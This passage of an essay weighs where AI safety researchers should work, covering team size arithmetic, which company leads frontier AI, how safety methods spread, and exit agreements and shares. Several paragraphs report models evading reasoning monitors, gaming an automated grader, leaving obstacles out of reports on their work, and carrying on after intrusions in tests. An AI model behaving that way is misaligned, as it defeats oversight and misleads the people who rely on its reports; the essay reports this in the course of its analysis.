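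Shlegeris thinks one more person working on safeguards would add much less at Anthropic, because he expects many people there to try to put reasonable ones in place. He thinks working there may still make sense, especially for someone whose research other companies could use.

### Why the ten might achieve little

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind wrote in the thread that there are "approximately zero useful things" that leave other people's work unchanged. He thought Shlegeris underestimated how complicated AI products are and how many constraints their developers face. Another commenter agreed, adding that staff at such companies move on as soon as something barely works, so the benefit of changing it must outweigh the risk of breaking it.

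Shah allowed one exception, for after-the-fact checks on how staff use models inside the company, which would inconvenience people only slightly. Shlegeris answered that he mostly had internal use in mind and that Google's systems are more complicated than most.

Events at Google since then partly support both men. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) reports that the safety team has worked with Google's security teams to build monitoring into the AI agents that Google uses internally. A safeguard against misuse was harder to introduce because it touched many parts of Google's systems, but the company's safety framework helped by getting people to start early. The ten would have no such framework to cite and might have no security department willing to help.

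A team of ten would also have to spend time on office politics. Shah has described a choice between building influence to get safeguards adopted and producing better evidence and techniques. His own team leans towards evidence and techniques, which it can do because it has an ally in senior management. Ten people without such an ally may have to spend much of their week building influence.

So it matters who the ten are. Shah agreed with an earlier commenter that a very well-chosen group might achieve something, but that ten AGI safety researchers picked at random probably wouldn't accomplish much. Shlegeris accepted that some of the ten would need "serious hustle and political savvy", which he considers unusual among safety researchers. A candidate who has never persuaded a reluctant colleague to do something should lower her estimate of *r* at a small team.

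The thread also contains a dispute over computing power. Shlegeris had imagined the ten using 3% of the company's total. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt explained that this estimate started from 1%, the team's share of the company's roughly 1,000 researchers. He argued for more than 1% because some of the team's projects, such as monitoring internal use, would look sensible to managers for several reasons.

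Shah also started from 1% but lowered it to about 0.3%, though he thought a well-chosen group might get 1%. He reasoned that a safety team isn't doing the kind of research that needs the most computing power, and that the company must value the team's work less than other research, or other researchers would already be doing it. If the company spent $10 billion a year on computing, the three estimates would give the team $300 million, $100 million or $30 million.

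As a rough comparison, OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 members at the end and reportedly received 1% to 2% of the company's computing power. The same share per person would give ten people 0.4% to 0.8%. That team had a public promise and a co-founder behind it, so 3% looks much too high for ten people with neither. Shah did not think this settled the matter, because a team can do useful safety work with 0.3%.

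Other commenters worried about what the company might do in response. It could restrict information so tightly that the team can't see the riskiest projects, or stop hiring people who worry about misalignment because it concludes that they cause trouble. If AI did most of the research, a handful of trusted people could run the most dangerous project in secret. An irresponsible company might also forbid the team to publish evidence of risk. Shah added that information flows badly by default in any fast-moving organisation of more than 1,000 people, even if nobody is hiding anything.

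Shlegeris has since become less enthusiastic. In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, he still considers it reasonably likely that a few insiders with techniques that require little sacrifice from the company will be an important source of safety. But he now puts relatively more weight on pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices, and he worries that thinking about weak influence for so long has biased him towards small measures. He also warns that a company under pressure from regulators, the public or poorly informed staff will adopt whatever satisfies those groups, so an effective safeguard that requires little sacrifice could lose to a worse one that is easier to explain.

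### The arithmetic of one more hire

Suppose a team of *n* people produces a total benefit of *k* × ln(*n*), where *k* is a constant and ln is the natural logarithm, which rises quickly at first and then more and more slowly. One more person adds

*k* ln(*n* + 1) − *k* ln(*n*) = *k* ln(1 + 1/*n*) ≈ *k*/*n*

A new hire's contribution is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the team, so the same person adds about 30 times as much to a team of 10 as to a team of 300. A careless company won't adopt everything its safety team proposes. If the small team's company adopts only a third of the proposals, while the large team's company adopts all of them, the advantage falls to about 10 times.

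The answer depends heavily on the true curve, which nobody has measured. With the square-root rule used earlier to compare Google with Anthropic, the small team's advantage is about 5 times, and it falls to less than 2 times if its company adopts a third of its proposals. The company's importance also matters. If the outcome is six times less likely to depend on the small team's company, as in the two offers at the start, an advantage of 10 times in *r* becomes 1.7 times in *p* × *r*.

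The logarithm can't be right for the smallest teams, because ln(0) is minus infinity, which would make the first hire infinitely valuable. A real team of two may spend all its time on urgent requests. Suppose, then, that a team achieves nothing until it has more than 15 people, and that beyond 15 its benefit is *k* × ln(*n*/15).

| Assumption | Added by the 11th person | Added by the 301st person |
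|---|---|---|
| Companies adopt every proposal | *k*/10 | *k*/300 |
| The small team's company adopts a third | *k*/30 | *k*/300 |
| A team needs more than 15 people | 0 | *k*/300 |

With a minimum size, the large team is the better choice unless several people join the small team together. Ten recruits who brought the small team from 10 to 20 people would produce *k* × ln(20/15), or about 0.29*k*, if the company adopted all their proposals. That is 0.029*k* each, nearly nine times what the 301st person adds to the large team. The value of joining a very small team therefore depends heavily on whether the company plans to hire more people.

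She would also need to be fairly sure that a minimum team size exists before choosing the large team because of it. If the small team is otherwise 10 times better, it still has the higher expected value unless she is more than 90% confident that 11 people are too few.

The minimum useful team size probably differs from job to job. Two or three people at xAI seem to have been enough to write a safety framework and run several rounds of safety training. Superalignment's roughly 25 people were too few to win an argument about computing power, and X's larger safety teams failed to stop the image editor. An engineer who builds filters can probably be useful on a team of three, but someone who hopes to change when the company launches its models may need many more allies.

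A threshold can also favour joining a large team. One participant in *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic* thought in 2024 that Anthropic's safety culture was not yet good enough but was close enough to get there. If so, one of the next few recruits could make an unusually large difference despite the team's size. To meet his threshold, among other things, Anthropic would have to plan, in at least some circumstances, to argue strongly for a worldwide government shutdown of AI development lasting 20 years or more.

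### Weakest links and layers of protection

These sums assume that each person adds a small amount of safety. But the value of a hire also depends on how the parts of a company's safety work fit together. Another commenter on the same thread asked whether safety at an AI company was more like an O-ring or Swiss cheese.

In 1986 the failure of an O-ring, a rubber seal, destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, although almost everything else on board worked. If safety is like this, the weakest part can ruin the rest. In the Swiss cheese model, each layer of protection has holes, but a danger gets through only where the holes in all the layers line up.

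Suppose two companies each have three independent protections. Each protection works 90% of the time at the strong company and 30% at the neglected one. A new hire can halve the failure rate of one protection, which raises its success rate from 90% to 95% at the strong company or from 30% to 65% at the neglected one.

| Chance of staying safe | Strong company | Neglected company |
|---|---|---|
| Every protection must work | 72.9% → 77.0% (up 4.1 points) | 2.7% → 5.9% (up 3.2 points) |
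| One working protection is enough | 99.90% → 99.95% (up 0.05 points) | 65.7% → 82.9% (up 17.2 points) |

The neglected company gains hundreds of times as much from the hire if one working layer is enough, but the strong company gains slightly more if every part has to work, because a good part is worth little when the others are likely to fail. The second view gives safety researchers a reason to gather at one company, although the commenter thought people who hold it might also be less keen on working at any frontier company.

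Real companies have some of each. Protecting model weights is close to a weakest-link problem, since a thief needs only one way in. Protection against misuse has more layers, because a criminal may have to get past the model's training, the filters around it and the staff who ban accounts. But the layers aren't independent, although the table assumes they are. OpenAI left its newest safeguards off during the test in July, and a single decision of that kind can remove several layers.

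A whole company may also be the weakest link. Suppose each company is safe only if all its protections work, and the world is safe only if both companies are. Before the hire, the chance that the world is safe is 0.729 × 0.027, or about 2%. Joining the strong company raises it by 0.1 percentage points, and joining the neglected one raises it by 2.3, about 21 times as much. Anyone who thinks an AI escaping from any leading company could cause a catastrophe therefore has a strong reason to want some safety staff at all of them, as Shlegeris does.

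### How many safety staff each company has

Companies rarely publish how many safety staff they employ, and people who count them disagree on whom to include. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson tried to count them at four companies in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, and called the result "a rough estimate". Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, which summarises her column, says she found about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That was about 3.4% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees.

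About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI and two or three were at xAI, which leaves about 170 at Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined.

| Company | Safety staff | Who counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 200 | people working full-time on safety in March 2026 (Olson's estimate) |
| Anthropic and Google DeepMind | about 170 together | the remainder of the same estimate |
| xAI | two or three | the same estimate; matches reports about its team against major harms in 2025 |
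| Meta | at least 14 | named authors of its April 2026 safety report, some of whom may mainly do other work |
| Z.ai | at least 3 | contributors to the safety framework written with Concordia AI |

OpenAI's 200 safety staff must include many people who work on the safety of current products, since Superalignment was only about an eighth of that size and OpenAI has closed other long-term teams too. All 200 may do useful work, but a researcher interested in loss of control would have far fewer close colleagues than that.

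The figure for Anthropic is hard to reconcile with its roughly 60 research teams in late 2025. Even if nearly all of the 170 people worked there, each team would have fewer than three members. Those 60 teams also studied economic effects, so Olson probably used a narrower definition. Her count is also out of date, because Anthropic announced in November 2026, eight months after her column, that it was moving more than 100 other employees to safety work.

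Google DeepMind's safety staff are hard to count for a different reason. Shah and Farquhar describe their group as the main one there working directly on technical approaches to existential risk, but they don't say how many people it has. In 2025, *AGI safety and alignment Google DeepMind is hiring* described the team as small relative to Google but responsible for a safety approach that applies across the company. In 2024, work on the Frontier Safety Framework mostly took place inside that team, but it has since spread to a huge number of teams across Google. Most of the people who contribute to it are now outside the central team, and many spend most of their time on other work, so it is unclear whom to count.

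The xAI figure may now be too low, because the company began recruiting safety staff after the image scandal. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence gathered up to 3 June, still found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there. Some of the evidence may be missing because xAI, unlike Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, did not answer the institute's survey.

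Counts of the wider field have the same problem with definitions. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* listed one institute with 25 full-time staff, but a commenter who worked there guessed that only about a quarter of them worked on the relevant subject. The commenter also saw no reason to include Google DeepMind but leave out Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

These numbers show that xAI's team was far smaller than OpenAI's, but they are too rough to put into the logarithmic rule, which would make the next hire on a team of three worth nearly 60 times as much as the next on a team of 200. The more useful *n* is the number of people who would do the same job if the candidate turned it down. That number can be small even at a company with hundreds of safety staff.

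Google DeepMind's recruiters, Farquhar and Shah (2026), make this argument in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*. They say that much of their team's recent work plausibly would not have happened otherwise. They single out technical tools for governance, such as ways to measure AI progress over several years, and research aimed at much more capable future systems. They are trying to attract applicants, but their claim is specific enough for a candidate to check by looking for similar projects at other companies.

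A large team can also make a newcomer more productive. She can learn from experienced colleagues, whereas on a team of three she may have nobody to check her work. Large teams can help outsiders too. Shah and Farquhar's group advised more than 70 outside projects in two years, and some of its alumni now work on safety at Anthropic, OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute.

An ordinary member of a large team rarely has power over the biggest decisions. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, Greenblatt doubts that normal employees at Anthropic can sway such decisions by pressuring its leaders, though he thinks evidence could change the leaders' minds. The 301st member of a safety team would therefore do better to run an experiment that nobody else is running than to join just to argue for caution. This matters more for anyone applying to Anthropic now, because many of the people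 who transferred to safety work there came from teams that train and run models. The company may therefore need another good engineer less, and need someone who already knows which safety problems to give the newcomers more.

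## Whether safety work counts most at the company that gets there first

An experiment that nobody else is running may still achieve little if the company's models never matter much. This is the case for joining whichever company seems likely to build transformative AI first, meaning AI able to change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. If one developer's system determines the outcome, perhaps by taking over AI research and leaving every rival behind, only that system's safeguards will matter, however good the safety work elsewhere. In the formula, *p* would be close to 1 for the winner and close to 0 for everyone else, so joining a crowded safety team at the winning company would do more good than joining a neglected one elsewhere.

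The argument assumes that a single company will be decisive. It also assumes that safety methods mostly stay at the company that invented them, and that the company in the lead will stay there, because otherwise a candidate can't tell which company to join.

### How long a company stays in front

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests of language models into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year from March 2023, and no model since has led for as long as four months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median model led for about seven weeks.

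Those figures include the times OpenAI overtook its own models, which don't matter to someone choosing an employer. Between February 2024 and September 2026, first place passed from one company to another 12 times. Two of those changes happened on 5 February 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI both released record-setting models. The other 10 average about one every three months, which is roughly how long it can take to get hired and start work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all held the lead, but Meta and xAI never have.

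The average hides one long stretch. These are the record-setting models since November 2025, with scores from Epoch's table and, for the last three, from Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*:

| Model | Company | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 2025 | 153.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | December 2025 | 154.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 5 February 2026 | 155.6 |
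| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | March 2026 | 157.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April 2026 | 161.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | mid-2026 | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | September 2026 | 164 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | 166 |

Apart from the same-day swap in February, OpenAI led for nearly nine months, but its lead was sometimes too small to mean much. In June, ProPakistani reported that Epoch had put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. A later edition of Epoch's table reverses that order, with GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points, but the uncertainty range for each model is more than 10 points wide.

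Which company leads also depends on the skill being measured. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. If the company that first automates its own research wins, the software score may be the better guide, and in September Anthropic's was higher.

Three more flagships came out in November. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the separate index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, overtaking Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. GPT-6.2 Astra took second place, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A day later Google's Gemini 4 Neon came third with 61, one point above Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*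 (2026). Anthropic's lead depends on running Fable at its most expensive setting. At the next setting down, "everyone is tied at 62", according to thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

Companies can also fall out of contention. In July 2025 xAI's Grok 4 matched OpenAI's o3 on Epoch's index, at 147.1 points. By the following April, xAI had gained less than 2 points with Grok 4.3, while the record had risen by almost 11. Meta's Muse Spark was closer that month, about 3 points behind the leader.

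More computing power would not have been enough to save xAI. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, seven to eight times as many as GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored 3 points higher. Epoch labels both estimates speculative. Its estimate for DeepSeek's V4-Pro is firmer, and that model nearly matched GPT-5's score in April 2026 with about a seventh of GPT-5's calculations. The fact that Google owns its computers is therefore only a weak reason to expect it to be first.

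A candidate can use this record to narrow the field to three companies, but not to pick the winner. Even the shortlist could be wrong, because the indexes mostly rank released models. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models, so if it now pulled ahead in private, outsiders might not know for months.

### Whether a lead of two months could be enough

Whether a lead of a month or two is long enough to decide anything depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose company B is always two months behind company A on the same path. Then A's AI becomes able to do research, and A's progress becomes ten times as fast. By the time B's AI can do research too, A has made progress that would have taken 20 months at the old speed. B is still two months behind, but the gap in what their systems can do is ten times as large as before.

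If AI companies stay close together while progress is at ordinary speed, that is therefore poor evidence that they will still be close in the final stage. Someone who agrees with Christiano that AI may soon improve itself very fast, without human researchers, has good reason to care which company is ahead when that starts.

The models on sale don't seem capable enough yet. Epoch gave some of its own work to six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two at the top of its index. None met the standard it sets for employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The test doesn't rule out faster progress inside the companies, because writing a research group's reports is a different job from improving a model.

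Rivals can also buy some of the leader's advantage by paying to use its models. thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that reached the "High" level for AI self-improvement in the company's own safety framework. Rivals could no longer buy this kind of help if the leader decided that its best research model was too valuable to sell.

A single decisive builder is possible, and more likely if self-improvement is fast, but nothing on the market shows that one is coming. The assumption that there will be one also matters to people who want to concentrate on one trustworthy company. The participant in *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic* who thought Google DeepMind's culture was beyond repair hoped that Anthropic could become "the one actually good scaling lab". He admitted he found it hard to explain why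 having one would help. It might help because the good company gets there first, though that is a gamble when the lead changes so often. It might also help because the other companies copy what it does.

### Safety methods that spread, and one that didn't

Companies copy one another's safety methods. Anthropic, for example, later used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano had helped invent at OpenAI. That method spread easily because it also made models more useful.

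The Agentic Misalignment test is a better example for a safety researcher. Anthropic's researchers published it in 2025, and Meta ran it on Muse Spark the next year. Nobody outside Meta knows how much of the large improvement in Muse Spark 1.1 the test prompted, but it gave Meta's staff a bad score to improve and rivals' better scores to aim for.

Restricting access to hacking tools has also become common. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations must apply through a verification programme to use Claude Mythos 5.2, which lacks Fable's strong cyber safeguards. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS. Google offers the cyber version of Neon only to defenders it trusts. The three companies may have copied one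 another, or each may have decided separately that it didn't want criminals using its product.

The same is true of monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Google runs one that checks Neon's reasoning and actions in its own coding work and in products for customers. OpenAI also monitors its models' reasoning, but thezvi notes that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded such monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra did in some tests. Google had found that Argon could often evade it too. When several companies rely on one method and a model at one of them learns to defeat it, models at the others may do the same. A researcher who made the monitors harder to evade could therefore have a very large *e*, whichever of the companies employed her.

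In 2025, OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss before release by retraining it for misuse. This method has spread very little, and none of the other nine developers in the review by Casper and colleagues reported using it. Some of them published their reports before OpenAI's, so they had no example to copy. But the test also costs money, customers never see it, and a bad result may delay a launch, so it is less attractive than a monitor that a company can advertise.

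Someone also has to put a published method into practice. A member of Google DeepMind's alignment team who replied to Xu in 2024 thought it was important for every AGI company to have a good safety team. He was recruiting at the time, but he had a point, because Anthropic's test would not have helped with Meta's model if nobody at Meta had run it.

### When *p* stops mattering

The less a method depends on its inventor's employer, the less it matters whether that employer wins. In the two-offer example, the large company had *p* = 0.30, *r* = 10, *e* = 2 and *a* = 3, which made the offer worth 2 points. This is what happens to the offer if the engineer decides she was twice too hopeful about the company's chances, first with her original *e* and then with a much larger one:

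| | *e* = 2 | *e* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.30 | 3 + 2 − 3 = 2 | 3 + 20 − 3 = 20 |
| *p* = 0.15 | 1.5 + 2 − 3 = 0.5 | 1.5 + 20 − 3 = 18.5 |

Halving *p* lowers the offer's value by 1.5 points, which is three-quarters of the total if she does little exportable work but only 7.5% if she does a lot. If *e* is 20, she would lose 2 points at a company that stopped her from publishing a tenth of her work, more than she would lose from halving *p*. Someone like Carlini, who moved because he wanted to publish security papers more easily, may be right to care more about who approves papers than about which company is ahead.

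But *p* still matters when she compares two companies where she could publish equally well. With *e* at 20 for both, offer B is worth 21.5, and halving *p* at A increases B's lead from 1.5 to 3. B would be the better job, though both would be well worth taking.

The table treats *e* as a fixed amount, although in practice it depends on whether the winner adopts the work. Suppose a method reduces risk by *r* wherever the decisive system uses it, the inventor's own company always uses it, and any other winner does so with probability *t*. The expected benefit is

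*r* × [*p* + (1 − *p*) × *t*]

Raising *p* from 0.15 to 0.30 then adds 0.15 × *r* × (1 − *t*). With *r* at 10, the gain is 1.5 points if nobody else would adopt the method, and 0.3 points if another winner would adopt it four times out of five. The first-builder argument applies almost fully to a security engineer who guards one company's weights, because *t* is close to zero for her work, and much less to someone who designs public tests.

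### The least careful company near the frontier

If the world is only as safe as the least safe company near the frontier, being first doesn't make a company's safety work count more.

In a made-up example, four careful companies each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careless one has a 10% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that all five avoid a catastrophe is 0.99⁴ × 0.90, or 86.5%. Halving the risk at one careful company raises this by 0.4 percentage points. Halving it at the careless company raises it by 4.8 points, 11 times as much. Even reducing the careless company's risk from 10% to 9.5% would help slightly more than halving the risk at a careful one.

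On this view, the companies' values of *p* can add up to more than 100%, because the outcome can depend on several companies at once. The guess of 5% for xAI was based on the assumption that only one company's systems would be decisive. Someone who thinks any sufficiently capable model could start a catastrophe might give xAI 30% without lowering her figure for OpenAI.

The argument's weak point is the phrase "sufficiently capable". In April 2026 xAI's Grok 4.3 scored 148.9 on Epoch's index, less than GPT-5 had scored eight months earlier. If a danger first appears at a certain level of capability, the leading companies will reach that level months before xAI does. They may use that time to build defences, or they may cause the disaster themselves. The least careful company therefore matters most for dangers that remain after others have moved ahead, such as a model helping someone make a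 biological weapon. It matters less for the first system able to escape human control, because one of the leaders will probably build that system.

The least careful company may also be one of the leaders. Thezvi finds GPT-6.2 Astra "pretty misaligned" because it often goes beyond what users asked for and seems very good at pleasing an automated grader. In OpenAI's own tests, it was more likely than its predecessor to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Someone who agrees with Thezvi might conclude that OpenAI needs safety staff both because it is among the leaders and because its models behave worse. Others might say the same of Anthropic, since Claude carried on after breaking into real companies, whereas Gemini stopped.

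Joining the careless company also helps only if it lets her make changes. At xAI, a persuasive engineer might cut the risk by a twentieth, which would be enough in the example above, or she might be dismissed before changing anything.

As the near-tie in November suggests, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could instead build similar systems within months of one another, with none of them decisive alone. A candidate who expects this should give the three companies about the same *p* and choose between them on *r*, *e* and *a*. If they share an 80% chance equally, each has a *p* of about 0.27. If she became confident enough in one of them to raise its *p* to 0.35, an offer there with an *r* of 10 would gain 0.8 points. Finding a team where her *r* was 13 instead of 10 would add just as much.

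## Exit agreements, shares and the freedom to speak

A candidate who thinks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are about equally likely to matter can also ask how freely she could criticise each company, while working there and after leaving. Much of what outsiders know about safety inside these companies comes from former employees. Until May 2024, OpenAI used a contract that could silence its former employees for life.

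### OpenAI's lifelong promise of silence

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a "general release", in which they gave up legal claims against the company. It included a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise OpenAI. The promise had no end date, and anyone who signed it could not say that it existed. Employees who refused to sign, or who later broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Kelsey Piper, who first reported these terms publicly in Vox in May 2024, thought the shares were likely to be worth millions of dollars (quoted in Willison, 2024).

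Many companies offer departing employees extra pay for a similar promise. Those who decline lose only the extra pay, whereas OpenAI threatened to take back what people had already earned.

The secrecy helped the agreement survive, because people who had signed it could not warn their colleagues. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, left in April 2024 without signing because, he said, he wanted to stay free to criticise the company. He expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth, which TIME valued at roughly $2 million. He still had to respect a confidentiality agreement from when he joined, so he could not publish OpenAI's secrets to support any criticism.

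Altman responded quickly to Piper's report. He wrote, in a reply quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the threat should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents that made this last claim harder to believe. Altman had signed the incorporation documents that gave OpenAI power over the shares, and its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had signed exit papers.

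Executives sign many documents without reading every clause, so Altman may have been telling the truth. But even if he didn't know about the policy, somebody at OpenAI was applying it deliberately. The company gave at least one departing employee seven days to sign when the original contract allowed 60, and discouraged them from consulting a lawyer. When people objected to the threat against their shares, the company warned them instead that they might be left out of future share sales.

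OpenAI withdrew most of it on 23 May. NBC Los Angeles reported that the company told former employees it had not cancelled any vested shares and never would, whether or not they had signed, so Kokotajlo seems to have kept his. OpenAI also promised to remove the clause from its standard exit papers and to release former staff from it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to criticise the person. Senior people are more likely to have negotiated one, so the exception may cover some of the people who know most.

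Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* pointed out that few people had confirmed their release, and proposed that every former employee who was free to speak should say so in public. Silence would be only weak evidence that someone was still bound, since some people won't bother to make a statement. But it is sensible to ask former employees whether they have signed anything that limits what they can say before relying on their praise of a company.

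### Anthropic's agreements, and the other companies

Around the start of July 2024, a critic wrote that Anthropic had also asked at least one employee to sign a secret non-disparagement agreement. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had included non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic had decided that the practice conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since 1 June. Anyone who had signed could now say so, he said, and Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns.

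McCandlish expressed regret that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. But Neel Nanda, who had worked at Anthropic for six months and later joined Google DeepMind, said his agreement explicitly forbade him to reveal its existence or terms. Anthropic then said it was not denying that it had offered such agreements.

Nanda had accepted a cash payment in return for his promise when he left in mid-2022. He had no shares to lose and could have refused, but says he undervalued his freedom to speak and didn't seriously consider it. Anthropic released him from both the promise and the secrecy requirement when he asked.

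Anthropic's practice did less harm than OpenAI's because it put less money at risk, but it also kept outsiders from hearing criticism, without their knowing it. Anthropic could have disclosed its own agreements in May, when OpenAI's became public, but waited until someone accused it. Its promise not to enforce the old terms against people who raised safety concerns did not completely release everyone from those terms.

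In October 2024 Anthropic added a stronger promise to its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, that no non-disparagement clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed. The current version describes its governance commitments as similar to those in the previous version, but a candidate should check the exact wording, since the company has changed other parts of the policy.

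Much less is known about the other companies. Nobody seems to have published a standard exit agreement from Google DeepMind or xAI. Carlini publicly explained why he left Google DeepMind, which suggests that it doesn't silence everyone who leaves. Most of xAI's critics have spoken anonymously, perhaps because they are bound by a contract, own shares or want to keep working in the industry. A secret agreement would leave little public evidence, as OpenAI's did for years.

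In March 2025 an arbitrator ordered Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Meta, to stop promoting her memoir about the company, after Meta argued that the book broke the non-disparagement clause in her 2017 severance agreement. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* counts her among the people behind major revelations about Meta. She had not worked on AI safety, but Meta might enforce any similar promise signed by someone leaving a safety job there.

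### How shares affect speech without a contract

Shares can discourage criticism even if a company never threatens to take them away. A new employee usually has to wait before any of them vest. Suppose a company promises her $2 million in shares over four years, in equal monthly amounts, but she gets nothing if she leaves within six months. If she finds something alarming and resigns after four months, she forfeits about $167,000. By staying quiet for two more months, she could leave with $250,000.

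OpenAI removed this incentive in December 2025, when it ended its six-month wait for equity to begin vesting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). It had already cut the wait from 12 months that April, and xAI made a similar cut in the summer. OpenAI said it wanted to encourage new employees to take risks. The change also makes resigning early cheaper, which is a small advantage for a safety researcher who isn't sure she will be able to stay.

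The shares can also be hard to sell. OpenAI's staff mostly depend on tender offers, in which the company arranges for investors to buy shares. In at least two early offers, former employees could sell no more than $2 million each, while current staff could sell $10 million, according to a CNBC report reposted by Newsio. OpenAI also penalised people who had joined competitors. In June 2024 it told staff that current and former employees would take part equally from then on (Fortune, 2024). That removed much of the pressure on former employees, though OpenAI still decides when to hold an offer.

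Loyalty is a third influence. Someone who would accept losing money herself may not want to reduce the savings of people she likes, particularly if they are safety researchers who plan to give much of the money away.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is a good test of how much shares matter. He had worked on pretraining at OpenAI for three years, then done similar work at Anthropic for four months. Announcing his resignation on X on 8 September 2026, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he no longer gained from a high valuation.

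His sacrifice made the warning more credible, but Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. He feared that competition would make it cut corners later, and thought that what sometimes seemed like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China helped people justify going faster. This resembles the pattern Zarkesh described in his letter, though Coxon had far less time to observe it.

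Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the next day. Two current Anthropic employees publicly backed some of his claims, according to Fortune (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, agreed that its people really do believe AI could kill everyone. Anthropic staff can evidently say this without losing their jobs. But Amodei has warned of catastrophe himself, so their comments don't show what would happen to someone who criticized a particular launch.

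Amodei published his proposal for slowing down four days after the resignation. Coxon may have affected the timing, but Amodei already had other reasons to write it.

Coxon still owned OpenAI shares. At Stanford University on 9 November he called them "blood money" but said he liked money, which drew ridicule online. A few days later he promised to give their whole value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard (2026). The promise removes his personal gain, but it also gives the organisations he chooses a reason to hope OpenAI's share price stays high until they sell, which is awkward if they want to criticise the company.

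One exchange in the comments on Carlsmith's announcement that he was joining Anthropic also concerned whether someone who shapes Claude's values should own shares in the company. Some of Claude's instructions affect revenue, such as those on how readily to refuse a paying customer or how to talk about Anthropic's competitors. Someone who writes these instructions and has most of her savings in Anthropic could lean towards the profitable answer without noticing. Few people could detect this from outside, because most such instructions can be defended on other grounds.

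Refusing the shares would remove one source of bias, but she would still have a salary, friends at work and a wish to see her own project succeed. She would also lose money that she might need if she resigned on principle. A company could instead pay people in such roles more in cash and less in shares. If it won't, she could sell her shares as early as the rules allow and tell colleagues what she still owns. An evaluator who can recommend against a launch has much the same conflict of interest.

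### What Anthropic's listing changed

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November at $83 each. Staff could sell 10% of their shares that day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most staff must use a 10b5-1 plan, a written schedule that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date of each sale in advance. American rules require at least 30 days between making a plan and the first sale, and Anthropic requires 60 for many employees.

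The lock-up, an agreement not to sell shares for a fixed time after a listing, ends in stages. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* describes release dates that run well into 2027 and apply to former as well as current employees. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reports that small shareholders can start selling more on 15 December, while the seven co-founders must keep most of their shares for a year. An employee who resigns in protest in early December will therefore probably still own most of her shares when her criticism appears.

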